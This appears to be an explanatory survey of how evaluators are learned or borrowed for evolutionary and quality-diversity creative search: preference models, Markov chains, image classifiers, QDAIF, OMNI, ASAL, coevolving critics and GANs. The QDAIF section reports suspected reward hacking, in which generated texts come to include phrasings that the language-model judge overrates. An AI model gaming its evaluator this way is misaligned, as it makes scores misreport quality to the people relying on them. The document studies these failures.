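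Adding 10 to every score leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a high score means only that people tend to prefer an item to the others. A search can use the scores to rank 50 terrible tunes, but the scores don't show that all 50 are terrible. The formula also assumes that taste places all items on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of people who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

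Pooling different people's choices hides disagreement, just as averaging their ratings does. If half the audience prefers an abstract and half prefers a portrait, the two get the same score, as would two pictures that nobody can tell apart. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity Through Human Feedback*, make a related criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a generative model to produce outputs that people prefer. They argue that using it only to optimise average preferences makes it much less useful for tasks that need varied results.

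### What an accuracy figure means

Researchers usually test a preference model on pairs that were not in its training data and count how often it gives the higher score to the item the person chose. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Even an ideal model falls short of 100 percent, because people disagree.

Suppose that in every pair of items, 70 percent of people prefer the same one. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who is choosing. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 58 percent of the time, because both choose the more popular item in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of cases and the less popular one in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without having better judgement than they do. An accuracy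 of 70 percent is the best possible here, but it would be mediocre on pairs where 95 percent of people make the same choice.

A single accuracy figure also combines easy cases with hard ones. McCormack and Lomas trained a version of their network to sort Lomas's images into the artist's own categories, and it was right 87.0 percent of the time. It was right over 97 percent of the time on the half of the images where it was most confident, but only 67.6 percent of the time on the least confident quarter. The same probably holds for preferences. Telling a good picture from static is easy, but late in a run the evaluator mostly has to compare siblings that look almost alike. Strong selection also favours items that the model overrates, so its accuracy on existing pairs may not carry over to the winners of a search.

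Modelling one person avoids disagreement between people, but McCormack and Lomas acknowledge that an artist's judgement shifts over time and may not follow any well-defined function. A model fitted to several weeks of ratings averages over those shifts.

### Probability as the score

Researchers can also learn a score from a collection of admired works, without any ratings or choices. They fit a generative model to the collection and use the probability it assigns to any item as that item's fitness. Noise gets a very low score because nothing in the collection resembles it, so nobody has to provide bad examples.

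A Markov chain, one of the simplest models of this kind, records how often each note follows each other note. If D follows C half the time and E follows D 40 percent of the time, then a tune that starts on C has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of continuing with D and then E. Fernández and Vico mention the "Banal Tune-Maker", a Markov chain that Pinkerton built from several dozen nursery tunes in 1956. They also describe Bellgard and Tsang's 1992 harmonising network, which could measure the quality of its output relative to its training set.

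The difficulty is that the most probable item is usually dull, and a coin shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone flips it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row. Compared with any one particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, it is more probable by a factor of

$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}} = 1.5^{40} \approx 11 \text{ million}$$

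Yet almost nobody will ever see 100 heads, because the probability is about 7 in 10²³. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ different sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they turn up about 8 percent of the time. A typical result is one of an enormous number of individually improbable sequences. A search that maximises probability returns 100 heads instead of any of these.

The same thing happens with tunes. If D is the most common note after C, and C is the most common note after D, a search that maximizes probability under the Markov chain is likely to end up alternating between them. It will also favor short tunes, since each extra note multiplies the probability by a number below one. Averaging over the number of notes removes the bias toward short tunes but not the repetition. More data would not help in the coin example, because the model already has every probability exactly right and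 the mistake is treating the most probable work as the best one.

An alternative is to reward items whose probability is typical of the collection. If we measure the surprise of each flip as −log₂ of its probability, a typical sequence from this coin averages about 0.97 bits per flip, while 100 heads averages only 0.74. Scoring sequences by their closeness to 0.97 would therefore rule out 100 heads. But 60 heads followed by 40 tails would get a perfect score, because it has the same probability as any other sequence with 60 heads. A better model could detect that such a neat arrangement is unusual, but a typical work isn't necessarily good.

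Maximizing probability makes more sense when something else already constrains the result. Hidden Markov models can add chords to a melody by finding the most likely chord sequence given the notes. Microsoft's SongSmith used such a model, trained on 300 song sheets, to accompany a tune the user sang. The singer supplies the variety, and conventional chords often work well as accompaniment.

### Learning what counts as different

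All these models score one item at a time, but a quality-diversity search also needs features to assign each item to a cell of the archive. Hand-picked features may not match what people notice. If brightness is one of the features, a light and a dark copy of the same portrait will occupy different cells, although most viewers would call them the same picture.

Quality Diversity through Human Feedback, the method of Ding and colleagues, learns these features from people's judgements of similarity. One way to collect such judgements is to show a person picture A and ask whether B or C is more like it. The model places each picture at a point in a space with a few dimensions, and training adjusts the positions to agree with the answers. If the person says B, the penalty can be

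$$\max\left(0,\; m + d(A,B) - d(A,C)\right)$$

where d is the distance between two pictures and m is a safety margin. With m = 0.2, a distance of 0.9 from A to B and 0.5 from A to C gives a penalty of 0.6. Training then pulls B closer to A and pushes C away until C is at least 0.2 further from A than B is. After many such answers, the dimensions of the space reflect differences that people notice, and the search can divide them into cells just as it would divide brightness and symmetry.

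Ding and colleagues tested the method on standard problems in robotics and reinforcement learning, where experts already know useful features. It performed as well as hand-made features and clearly outperformed the best existing methods for discovering features automatically. They also used it to search the outputs of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The pictures became substantially more varied, and participants in user studies preferred the results. The image experiment is more relevant to creative work because there is no accepted list of the ways pictures can differ.

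Similarity judgements only determine where a picture goes in the archive. A separate quality score must still determine which picture stays in each cell, and any error in that score will affect every cell. The learned dimensions also depend on the pictures that people compared. If none of them contained text, the model may have no dimension for it, and a page of handwriting could compete for the same cell as a drawing of tangled string.

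## The case for using a pretrained model as the evaluator

Lomas spent several weeks rating images to train a model of one artist's taste. Supporters of pretrained evaluators think most of this labour is unnecessary, because people have already labelled millions of photographs and constantly write about which stories gripped or bored them. A large model trained on this material should have absorbed much of what people notice and value. If so, a search can use it as an evaluator without collecting new labels.

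Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* for using a pretrained language model to judge interestingness. They think hand-written formulas for it consistently fail, since a search can satisfy a novelty formula with endless trivial variations, whereas language models have already learned a sense of what is interesting from their training text. This is plausible, but such a model, like any other that learns from past examples, may still judge badly when a search produces something nobody has written about.

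### Innovation Engines

The first systems of this kind used an image classifier. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the Innovation Engine in 2015 to automate what Picbreeder's users had done by hand. Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. The evaluator was a neural network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories such as starfish and goblet. The search algorithm was MAP-Elites with one cell for each category, and the candidates were CPPN images like Picbreeder's. An image's score in each cell was the network's confidence that it belonged to that category. Each new image competed in all 1,000 cells and replaced the occupant of any cell where it scored higher.

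The network first gives the image a raw score z for each category, and then converts these into confidences that add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence in category } k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image has a raw score of 10 for starfish and 0 for the other 999 categories. The model's confidence for starfish is then 0.96. If another image scores 10 for both Japanese spaniel and Blenheim spaniel and 0 for the rest, the confidence for each breed is only 0.49, even though the image may be an excellent picture of a dog. Confidence therefore measures how clearly an image belongs to one category rather than the others, not how good the image is.

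In a search of the same kind, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) report in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 88 percent after 5,000 generations. The same network's median confidence was 87 percent on real photographs that it classified correctly. Images evolved pixel by pixel reached only 22 percent, even with four times as many generations. Confidence was lowest for cats and dogs, and the researchers suggest that this may be because ImageNet has so many similar breeds, as in the spaniel example.

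Many of the high-scoring images were unrecognisable to people who did not know the intended category, but they could still be attractive. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5 percent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 percent. Their entry was accepted and won an award. The jury's approval is better evidence of the variety of patterns that the search produced than of the accuracy of its scores, since an image can work as abstract art without resembling its intended category. The researchers had also chosen which images to submit, so people still made the final selection.

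Earlier evidence suggested that a classifier trained on photographs could also label evolved images sensibly. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one on images that Picbreeder users had bred and named, its top label was often related to the user's name for the image.

### Solid objects from a judge of flat pictures

Lehman, Risi and Clune used the same approach to evolve three-dimensional objects, although the classifier was trained only on flat images. Their CPPN sets the colour and amount of material at each point of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. The program wraps a surface around the dense regions, draws the object from six angles, and multiplies the classifier's confidences for the six views. This penalises objects that look right from only one side. Six views at 0.9 give a score of 0.53, while five at 0.95 and one at 0.1 give 0.08.

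The researchers added cells for broader categories, such as dogs in general, where an object's score is the sum of the model's confidence in each breed. The spaniel above would score 0.98 there and could survive as an ancestor of dogs of a more specific breed. They also made the program choose parents less often from cells that had stopped producing successful offspring. In ten short runs of each version, these changes raised average confidence significantly.

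Letting evolution choose the background colour also helped. The researchers had suspected that a network trained on photographs might recognise a fish only against blue water. An object's score can therefore depend partly on its background.

Each of the two full runs made 2.5 million evaluations and took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. In the better run, 18.2 percent of cells held an object with an average confidence above 0.85. Results for particular dog breeds and complicated subjects such as a grocery store often stopped improving.

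Lehman and colleagues asked 23 volunteers to rank three images by how closely they resembled a named category. One image had a confidence score above 0.95 for that category, one had a score near 0.2, and the third showed an object evolved for a different category. Across 20 such questions, the volunteers ranked both relevant objects significantly above the unrelated one, which never ranked first. This is good evidence that the scores are somewhat meaningful to people, but the test was easy because it covered only categories where evolution had succeeded and the volunteers knew which category to look for.

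The researchers also had five of the objects 3D-printed, photographed them, and gave the photographs to the classifier. Its first choice was correct for the starfish and close for the mushroom, which it labelled a bolete, a type of wild mushroom. It labelled the hammerhead shark a hammer.

### Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback

An image classifier can judge only the categories it learned in training, whereas a language model can answer a question about almost any property of a text. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used this to run MAP-Elites on creative writing. In one experiment, the texts were short stories about a spy and a politician, and the archive arranged them in 20 cells from romance to horror. The method works as follows:

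1. The researchers supply three example stories that cover the range. A language model reads them and writes more, which fill the first cells of the archive.
2. The program picks a stored story at random and puts it in a prompt as an example. The language model writes a new story in a similar vein. This takes the place of random mutation, and the offspring is still a readable story.
3. A second language model, trained to follow instructions, receives the new story and a question about whether it is a good story on the requested topic. The quality score comes from the probability that the model gives to its answer, so a "yes" at 0.99 beats a "yes" at 0.90.
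4. The program asks the same model whether the story is romance or horror. The probabilities of the two answers determine the story's cell.
5. The new story competes for that cell on its quality score, as in any MAP-Elites search.

The cells are narrower towards the ends of the scale because the model's probabilities do not rise evenly as a story becomes more frightening. When the cells were equal in width, moving from one to the next did not match the changes that readers notice.

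The other experiments used opinions about eating vegetables, arranged from negative to positive, and the same spy stories, arranged by happy or tragic ending or by both genre and ending. Bradley and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones. Two sampled repeatedly from the original examples, in a fixed or shuffled order. A third added every new text to a pool of examples, and the fourth kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts in the pool. Each method ran five times for 2,000 steps.

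The main measure was the QD score, which adds up the quality of the best text in every cell. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback scored significantly higher than all four alternatives in every experiment. This comparison favours the method, because the QD score uses ratings from the same language model that guided the search.

### What readers thought of the texts

Bradley and colleagues therefore had people judge a sample. Two readers independently rated each text from 1 to 5 and put it in a category, such as romance, horror or neither. A "human QD score" combined the ratings with the number of categories that readers found in each set.

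| Method | Human QD score | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same examples, fixed order | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Same examples, shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Keep only the 100 best | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Growing pool, no selection | 0.606 | 3.30 |

Sampling from a fixed prompt without search did nearly as well on the combined measure, so the large advantage has almost disappeared, and readers liked the sampled texts more. The numbers are also noisy. Each average comes from 30 ratings, and shuffling the examples changed the rating by 0.63, so a gap of 0.005 between the top two methods means very little. The readers were co-authors and colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced each text.

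The language model was better at sorting texts into categories than at producing a clear win. It agreed with a reader about a text's category 73 percent of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the model agreed with them 95 percent of the time. These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

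Human ratings generally rose with the model's quality score, but not among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which texts come to include phrasings that the model overrates. Although this range is narrow, it contained a good share of the sample, because they had chosen their score ranges to hold similar numbers of texts. Long MAP-Elites runs also end up in this range, because the score in each cell can only rise.

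In another experiment, the researchers used larger models to write the stories, and readers' average rating rose from 3.43 for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to 4.03 for one with 70 billion. The QD score did not rise with model size and was lowest for the largest model, so choosing between these two models by QD score would have meant picking the one readers rated lower.

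How the model gives its judgement also matters. Bradley and colleagues tried replacing the questions with embeddings, scoring each opinion piece by how close its embedding was to that of a short description of the topic. The search then produced texts that closely resembled the description. Averaged over four versions of the search, readers rated these texts 1.85 out of 5, compared with 3.23 when the model answered questions. Both figures come from small samples, but the gap is much larger than the one between the methods in the table.

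### Poems by GPT-4

Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write poems and to judge them. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (such as haiku and ballad) and five tones (such as happy and mysterious). At each step, GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different genre and tone, rated the result from 1 to 10, and identified its genre and tone. Repeated ratings of the same poem never differed by more than one point, so the ratings were consistent, but this does not show that they were accurate.

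After 200 steps, the search had a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250. Asking for 200 poems without further guidance scored 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time scored 99, so building on earlier results helped. Because the search left some cells empty, the researchers also tried naming a random genre and tone in each request. This version did only about as well as a simple loop that asked GPT-4 for poems the same way but without a parent poem. Evolution may add little to the score when the wanted categories are already known and the model can write in all of them. Bradley and colleagues still see a use for parent poems, because a rewrite can carry over their imagery and give the user more control.

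### Choosing what to learn next

OMNI uses a language model to decide which tasks a learning program should practise. The program controls a character in a simulated world and can attempt a huge number of tasks. Most are too hard for it at any given time, so a common approach is to practise tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the success rate has recently changed. But endless tasks meet this criterion while being pointless to learn, such as rearranging the cutlery in slightly different ways.

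Zhang and colleagues add a second filter. They tell a language model which tasks the character already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. The probability of practising task i is then

$$p_i = \frac{m_i L_i}{\sum_j m_j L_j}$$

where L is learning progress and m is 1 for an interesting task or 0.001 for a boring one. The model therefore gives only a two-way verdict, and a conventional formula does the rest.

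One test used a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting and mixed them with 90 boring tasks and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the interesting and boring tasks all have equal learning progress and the difficult ones have none, 86 percent of practice goes to boring tasks without the language model. With the model, the figure falls to 0.6 percent if it labels every task correctly.

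Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in a grid world with written instructions and in a realistic simulated home. It did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. In Crafter, however, the boring tasks were numerical repeats of the interesting ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood instead of one. Recognising a repeat is much easier than telling a promising new idea from a dull one. The researchers had also decided in advance which tasks were interesting.

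*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. The system keeps an archive of tasks that a simulated robot has mastered or failed. A language model reads a small group of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another call turns the description into code for the simulated world and the robot's reward, with up to five attempts to fix errors. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. If so, the robot trains on it, and an automatic detector judges whether the robot succeeded.

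The second check exists partly because the model that proposes a task cannot read the whole archive at once. Faldor and colleagues also argue that judging an idea is often easier than producing one. They compare the process to a researcher starting from a few papers and then searching the literature before publishing. They report that the system keeps inventing new tasks and adapts their difficulty to what the robot can do. A growing archive is weaker evidence that people would find the tasks interesting, since every task in it had to pass a language model's check. If the proposing and checking models share a blind spot, the second check will miss the resulting errors.

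### Searching for artificial life

Artificial-life researchers build simulations in which simple rules produce complicated, lifelike behaviour. They have usually found these rules by intuition and trial and error. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) automate the search with a method called ASAL. Its evaluator is CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet so that a picture and a matching description have similar embeddings.

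ASAL can search in three ways. Let v(T) be the embedding of the simulation's image at time T, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the similarity of two embeddings.

- To find a simulation that matches a description with embedding d, ASAL maximises ⟨v(T), d⟩. The user can give different descriptions for different times.
- To find a simulation that keeps changing, it looks up the most similar earlier image for each moment and minimises the average of those similarities:

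$$\text{average over } T \text{ of } \max_{T' < T} \langle v(T), v(T') \rangle$$

- To find a varied set of simulations, it minimises the similarity between each one and its nearest neighbour in the set.

The second score handles repetition well. If a simulation flickers between two very different images, each image differs sharply from the one just before it. But from the third image on, each one repeats an earlier image, so the simulation gets the worst possible score for those images.

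The description search found rules that turn one cell into two, and these also worked from a different starting state. In Particle Life, where coloured particles attract or repel one another, it could produce "a caterpillar" only with at least 1,000 particles. For the second kind of search, Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The Game of Life, which people have long found absorbing, ranked in the top 5 percent. That is reassuring, but the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules. The third search found forms resembling cells and bacteria in a system called Lenia. In a simulation of bird-like objects, it rediscovered flocking and found snaking and circling.

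The researchers tested how much CLIP contributed by replacing it in the third search. They judged the results by eye and found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and both much better than comparing raw pixels. This supports the main claim of this approach, because only the measure of similarity changed, not the search method. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on many images, with or without captions.

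Only the first of the three scores rewards a particular result, and it is close to the embedding score that failed badly on opinion pieces. It works better here probably in part because a few simple rules can't draw arbitrary pictures, which leaves fewer ways to exploit CLIP. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata, their most flexible type of simulation, out of the second search because they suspected it might produce novelty without meaningful structure.

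### Limits that supporters acknowledge

Someone still has to decide which kinds of variety matter when a pretrained model is the evaluator. Bradley and colleagues note that a search for stories of different genres will not explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone asks for it. In one run, they arranged stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero. Many of the results focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact, which an author would care about. They suggest using a language model to propose the dimensions of variety, much as OMNI uses one to pick out interesting tasks.

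The evaluator's standard for what makes an object interesting also stays fixed while the system explores a large space of objects, as Lehman, Risi and Clune accept. In the philosopher Margaret Boden's terms, this is exploratory but not transformational creativity. Clune told Vice in *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* that a real breakthrough would need unsupervised learning, in which a network finds categories in data instead of getting them from people.

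Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness is subjective. Their score uses CLIP as a proxy for a human observer, so a change that people would find fascinating adds little to the score if it barely changes CLIP's embedding.

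## The case for training the evaluator alongside the search

The classifiers and language models in the last section stay the same throughout the search. Machado and colleagues argue that with any fixed evaluator, whether written by hand or learned, the search tends to converge on one type of image, which depends on the peculiarities of the score and of the program that makes the images. They propose training the evaluator on what the search produces, so that a type of image stops scoring well once the search has made a lot of it.

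### Singers and critics that evolve together

In the late 1990s, Peter Todd and Gregory Werner built a system in which tunes and their judges evolve together. This is called coevolution, because changes in each group affect which members of the other succeed. Todd and Werner borrowed the idea from birdsong, which Darwin thought had evolved because females chose mates by their songs.

In *On Computational Models of the Evolution of Music*, Miranda, Kirby and Todd (2003) describe a model in which each male "composer" carries a tune of 32 notes, chosen from 24 pitches. Each female "critic" carries a Markov chain, a 24-by-24 table of how likely it expects each pitch to be after any given pitch. A critic hears a few randomly chosen composers, mates with the one whose tune it scores highest, and has one child. The child's tune and table mix those of both parents, with some mutations.

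A composer can have many children or none, depending on how many critics choose its tune. Every critic has exactly one child per generation whichever tune it chooses, so the system never directly rewards good judgement. A critic's preferences spread only if they pass to descendants whose tunes succeed.

Todd and Werner tried several ways of scoring a tune. When critics simply preferred likely transitions, the tunes often degenerated into one repeated note or two alternating notes, the same failure that comes from maximising probability under any Markov chain. Scoring by surprise gave the most interesting results. For each note, the critic takes the probability of the pitch it most expected and subtracts the probability of the pitch it heard:

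$$\text{score} = \sum_t \left[\max_k P(k \mid n_{t-1}) - P(n_t \mid n_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $n_t$ is the note at position $t$, and $k$ runs over all 24 pitches. Suppose a critic expects G after C with probability 0.75 and E with probability 0.15. E then adds 0.60 to the score, while G adds nothing. If a critic considers all 24 pitches equally likely after some note, no next note can be surprising, so random notes are not the best strategy. A high-scoring tune has to move to notes that create a strong expectation and then violate it.

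Todd reports the results in a chapter of *The Origins of Music*, edited by Wallin, Merker and Brown. Populations of 1,000 ran for 1,000 generations, and the critics' first tables came from folk tunes. In some runs the tables coevolved with the tunes, and in others they stayed fixed, with daughters inheriting exact copies of their mothers' tables. To measure variety, Todd compared each tune with a "modal song" containing the most common note at each position. With surprise scoring and two composers per critic, most tunes differed from the modal song in about 18 of the 32 positions when the critics coevolved, and in about 11 when they were fixed.

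This supports the case for a changing evaluator, but the number of composers each critic heard had a larger effect. When critics chose among 20 composers instead of two, most tunes ended up differing by only one or two notes from the most common song. Weaker selection therefore preserved more variety than coevolution did.

Miranda and Todd (2007) point out in *Computational Evolutionary Musicology* that the model does not explain where the critics' expectations come from, since the researchers had to supply the first ones. Nothing then ties the critics to human listeners, and Todd and Werner warned that such a system could quickly develop its own aesthetic.

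### Paintings against the system's own images

Machado and colleagues wanted an evaluator that would keep changing without losing its connection to human art. They trained a neural network to distinguish images made by NEvAr, their program for evolving picture formulas, from 3,322 works by 14 famous artists, including Monet, Klee and Picasso. They call the human works an "inspiring set". Nobody had to rate anything, because whether an image came from NEvAr is a matter of fact. The process works as follows:

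1. NEvAr generates 3,500 random images.
2. The network trains to tell NEvAr's images from the paintings.
3. NEvAr evolves a population of 50 images for 50 generations. Images score highest if the network classifies them as paintings.
4. The 2,500 images from this run join NEvAr's side of the training set as counter-examples.
5. The process returns to step 2, and a newly trained network guides the next run.

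An image that scores well in one cycle becomes an example of what to avoid in the next. The researchers kept duplicates in the training set so that the images NEvAr produced most often would have the most influence on the next network.

The network receives 41 measurements of each image, such as average colour and how well the image compresses. It has two outputs between 0 and 1. O₁ is how strongly the image belongs with the paintings, and O₂ is how strongly it belongs with NEvAr's images. The fitness formula combines them:

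$$\text{fitness} = \left(\frac{1 + O_1 - O_2}{2}\right)^2 \times 10$$

For outputs of (0.3, 0.7), the bracketed term is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so fitness is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. For outputs of (0.7, 0.3), the term is 0.7 and fitness is 4.9. Machado and colleagues treat an image as classified as NEvAr's if its fitness is below 0.9 and as a painting if its fitness is above 4.9. Between those values, the classification is undecided.

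A network that was always certain would be useless for guiding evolution, because nearly every early image would score close to zero and selection would have no basis for choosing among them. The researchers therefore ignored any training error smaller than 0.3, so the network could give intermediate outputs and evolution could improve an image gradually.

### How evolution got past an accurate classifier

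Machado and colleagues trained 30 networks of this design for the first cycle and used the best one. On validation images held out of training, the networks misclassified an average of only 0.635 percent, or about 9 of 1,364. Yet evolution produced an image that passed as a painting within four generations. The best image scored 0.55 in the starting population, 5.81 in population 4 and 9.51 in population 10.

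The likely reason is that the two training sets were easy to separate. Random formulas mostly produce very plain images, and the researchers had added a noise function to some of them, which produced very complicated ones. Most paintings fall between these extremes. A network could therefore do well by classifying images of medium complexity as paintings, and NEvAr could pass by producing any such image. The validation images came from the same two sources as the training images, so they could not reveal this weakness.

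Retraining made the search task harder. In the eleventh cycle, the best score stayed below 0.5 up to population 15, then jumped to 6.58 in population 16 and was soon close to 10. Every cycle started from the same random population, so differences between cycles came from the changing network rather than the starting population. Machado and colleagues saw clear changes of style from one cycle to the next. The eleventh settled on particular hues in muted colours, unlike anything in the earlier cycles. The evidence for these changes is the researchers' own visual judgement of a single sequence of cycles. They stopped after the eleventh cycle because the next networks had noticeably more trouble learning to separate the two sets of images.

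### Whether the images come closer to human art

Machado and colleagues predict that the images will approach paintings through an "erratic, but certain convergence", not steadily with every cycle. They explain this with a simplified example in which images differ in only two features. Paintings cluster around (4, 3) and NEvAr's images around (6, 4). A network can separate the two groups by classifying any image with a first feature of 5.5 or less as a painting. This rule also classifies an image at (0, 10) as a painting, although it is 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings and NEvAr's old images are only about 2.2 units from that centre.

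Evolution may therefore move away from the paintings at first. If it produces images whose first feature is about 1, those images become counter-examples, and the next network might accept only values between 2.5 and 5.5. Later counter-examples could force the network to use the second feature too. Each cycle rules out more of the space, until in theory only the area around the paintings remains.

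The word "certain" is justified only if both evolution and the network can always cope with the next cycle. With 41 measurements instead of two, an image can also differ from NEvAr's images in far more ways without resembling a painting, and eleven cycles can rule out only some of them. Even an image that matched the paintings on all 41 measurements might not look like a painting to a person.

The researchers' other networks give some evidence of this. After the eleventh cycle, they retrained several network designs on the enlarged set of images. The validation error of a network that used 18 of the measurements behind the fitness score rose from 1.6 percent at the start to 2.4 percent. A network that used 246 measurements, most of which had played no part in the fitness score, did about as well as before. So the evolved images had become harder to distinguish from paintings using the measurements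 behind the fitness score, but a network with more information could still tell them apart.

Because of the duplicates, some images could appear in both the training and validation sets, which inflates the accuracy figures. Machado and colleagues therefore also tested the networks that had guided the first and eleventh cycles on three new collections. The table gives the percentage of each collection that the networks classified as paintings.

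| Collection | First cycle | Eleventh cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by artists not in the training set | 99.68 | 96.88 |
| 947 paintings found through Google | 96.41 | 90.92 |
| 278 images that people bred with NEvAr and chose as favourites | 17.99 | 10.07 |

The researchers conclude that the later network recognises NEvAr's images better without becoming seriously worse on paintings. That is fair, although the share of masterpieces rejected rose almost tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.12 percent. The last row covers 278 images that people had picked because they liked them, and the later network rejected even more of these. This is a limitation of the whole approach, because the network learns whether an image looks like NEvAr's work and so penalises NEvAr's good images along with the dull ones.

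The network also tended to reject unusual human works. The works it misclassified most often included a pencil drawing by Modigliani and a picture of one of his sculptures, which stand out in a collection of mostly paintings.

### A larger version with an archive

In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 26,238 artworks, 120 measurements, and 30 separate searches in each cycle instead of one. Each search archived an image only if the network classified it as human art and it differed enough from the images already in the archive. When more than 15 of the 100 images in a generation passed as human art, the search began to select for novelty as well as for the network's score. When fewer than five passed, it went back to selecting for the score alone. Only archived images became counter-examples for the next cycle.

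The researchers also changed the inspiring set. If a newly trained network classified any human artworks as the system's own, they deleted those works and trained again until no such errors remained. They report 13 cycles, five of which appear here.

| Cycle | Images that passed as human art | Images added as counter-examples | Searches that succeeded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,283 | 30,110 | 30 |
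| 2 | 1,426 | 250 | 22 |
| 6 | 1,105 | 433 | 21 |
| 8 | 191 | 31 | 7 |
| 13 | 842 | 352 | 17 |

In the first cycle, about a quarter of the images passed. The network had seen only random images from the system, so evolved images were new to it, but it still had to put them in one class or the other. Correia and colleagues write that these images looked like neither the random pictures nor the human art. Some were so low in contrast that they looked like a single flat colour. Others looked so much like the work of people using interactive evolution that one of the researchers asked why the chapter included user-guided images.

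Many images can also pass because the network is poor. The network that guided the sixth cycle misclassified 28 of the system's own earlier images, so evolution could return to old styles and still score well. Correia and colleagues think the thirteenth cycle was different. They found its images more detailed and refined than earlier ones, and some were unlike anything they had bred by hand. But they chose the published samples themselves and report no ratings from outside viewers.

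Deleting artworks weakens the link to human art that the inspiring set was meant to provide. By the end, Correia and colleagues had removed 649 works, or about 2.5 percent. Many were black-and-white engravings and drawings, but some were by Escher, Mondrian and Rothko. After the thirteenth cycle they removed four of Monet's paintings of Waterloo Bridge, and they say it was easy to see which evolved images had caused the confusion. They still expect the system to converge eventually on the aesthetic of the human works. But if evolved images come close to a human style, this procedure can delete that style from the inspiring set, and the next network will steer the search away from it.

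### The same contest in generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN also sets a producer of images against a judge, but both are neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image x came from a collection of real ones. They train on a shared objective:

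$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathrm{E}[\ln D(x)] + \mathrm{E}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training the discriminator, D, raises this value, and training the generator lowers it. If D gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the value is 2 ln 0.9, or −0.21. If the generated images become so convincing that D gives everything 0.5, the value falls to 2 ln 0.5, or −1.39.

A GAN's generator gets much more information from its evaluator than NEvAr does. Backpropagation through the image computes how each of the generator's weights affects the discriminator's output, whereas NEvAr receives only a score and has to try random changes. But evolution can work with almost any kind of program, while a GAN needs a generator whose output changes smoothly with its weights.

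A GAN succeeds when its images are indistinguishable from the real collection, and it can then keep making the same kinds of image. In the system of Machado and colleagues, images that the evaluator accepts become counter-examples, so the search has to find something else. GANs are therefore better suited to imitating a collection, and evolution with accumulating counter-examples is better suited to changing style.

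Soderlund and Blair (2018) combined the two approaches in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*. Their "artist" is an evolved program that computes a colour for each pixel position, and their "critic" is a convolutional network, a neural network designed for images. In each round, the critic is trained to rate real images near 0 and the artist's earlier images near 1. Evolution then searches for a program whose image the critic rates below 0.01. That image is added to the training set, and later programs can reuse the code that produced it.

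When the real images were small colour photographs, the first 20 or so images in a typical run were single solid colours. The next 30 or so were divided by straight lines, rather like flags, and later ones became steadily more complex. When the researchers used only photographs of ships, many of the results resembled ships or seascapes.

In another experiment the real images were handwritten digits, and many of the evolved images looked like digits. Nguyen and colleagues had found that CPPN images could score highly as digits without looking like them. Soderlund and Blair suggest that their method did better because it favours short programs. If so, limiting what the generator can easily draw may help as much as improving the critic.

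They also used the digits to compare critics trained on all the artist's earlier images with critics trained on only the latest ten. Each version had ten runs of 500 rounds, and the final critics then rated images from other runs. Critics trained from scratch on all the earlier images gave images from the ten-image runs an average rating of 99.3 percent, so they almost always classified them as generated. In the opposite test, the ten-image critics gave an average of only 2.0 percent, so they classified nearly all the images as real. This supports Machado and colleagues' decision to keep every old image as a counter-example.

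Critics trained on only ten images did better if they kept their weights from one round to the next instead of starting again. They gave an average of 35.3 percent to images that the restarted critics had rated at 2.0 percent, so they apparently retained something from images no longer in their training set.

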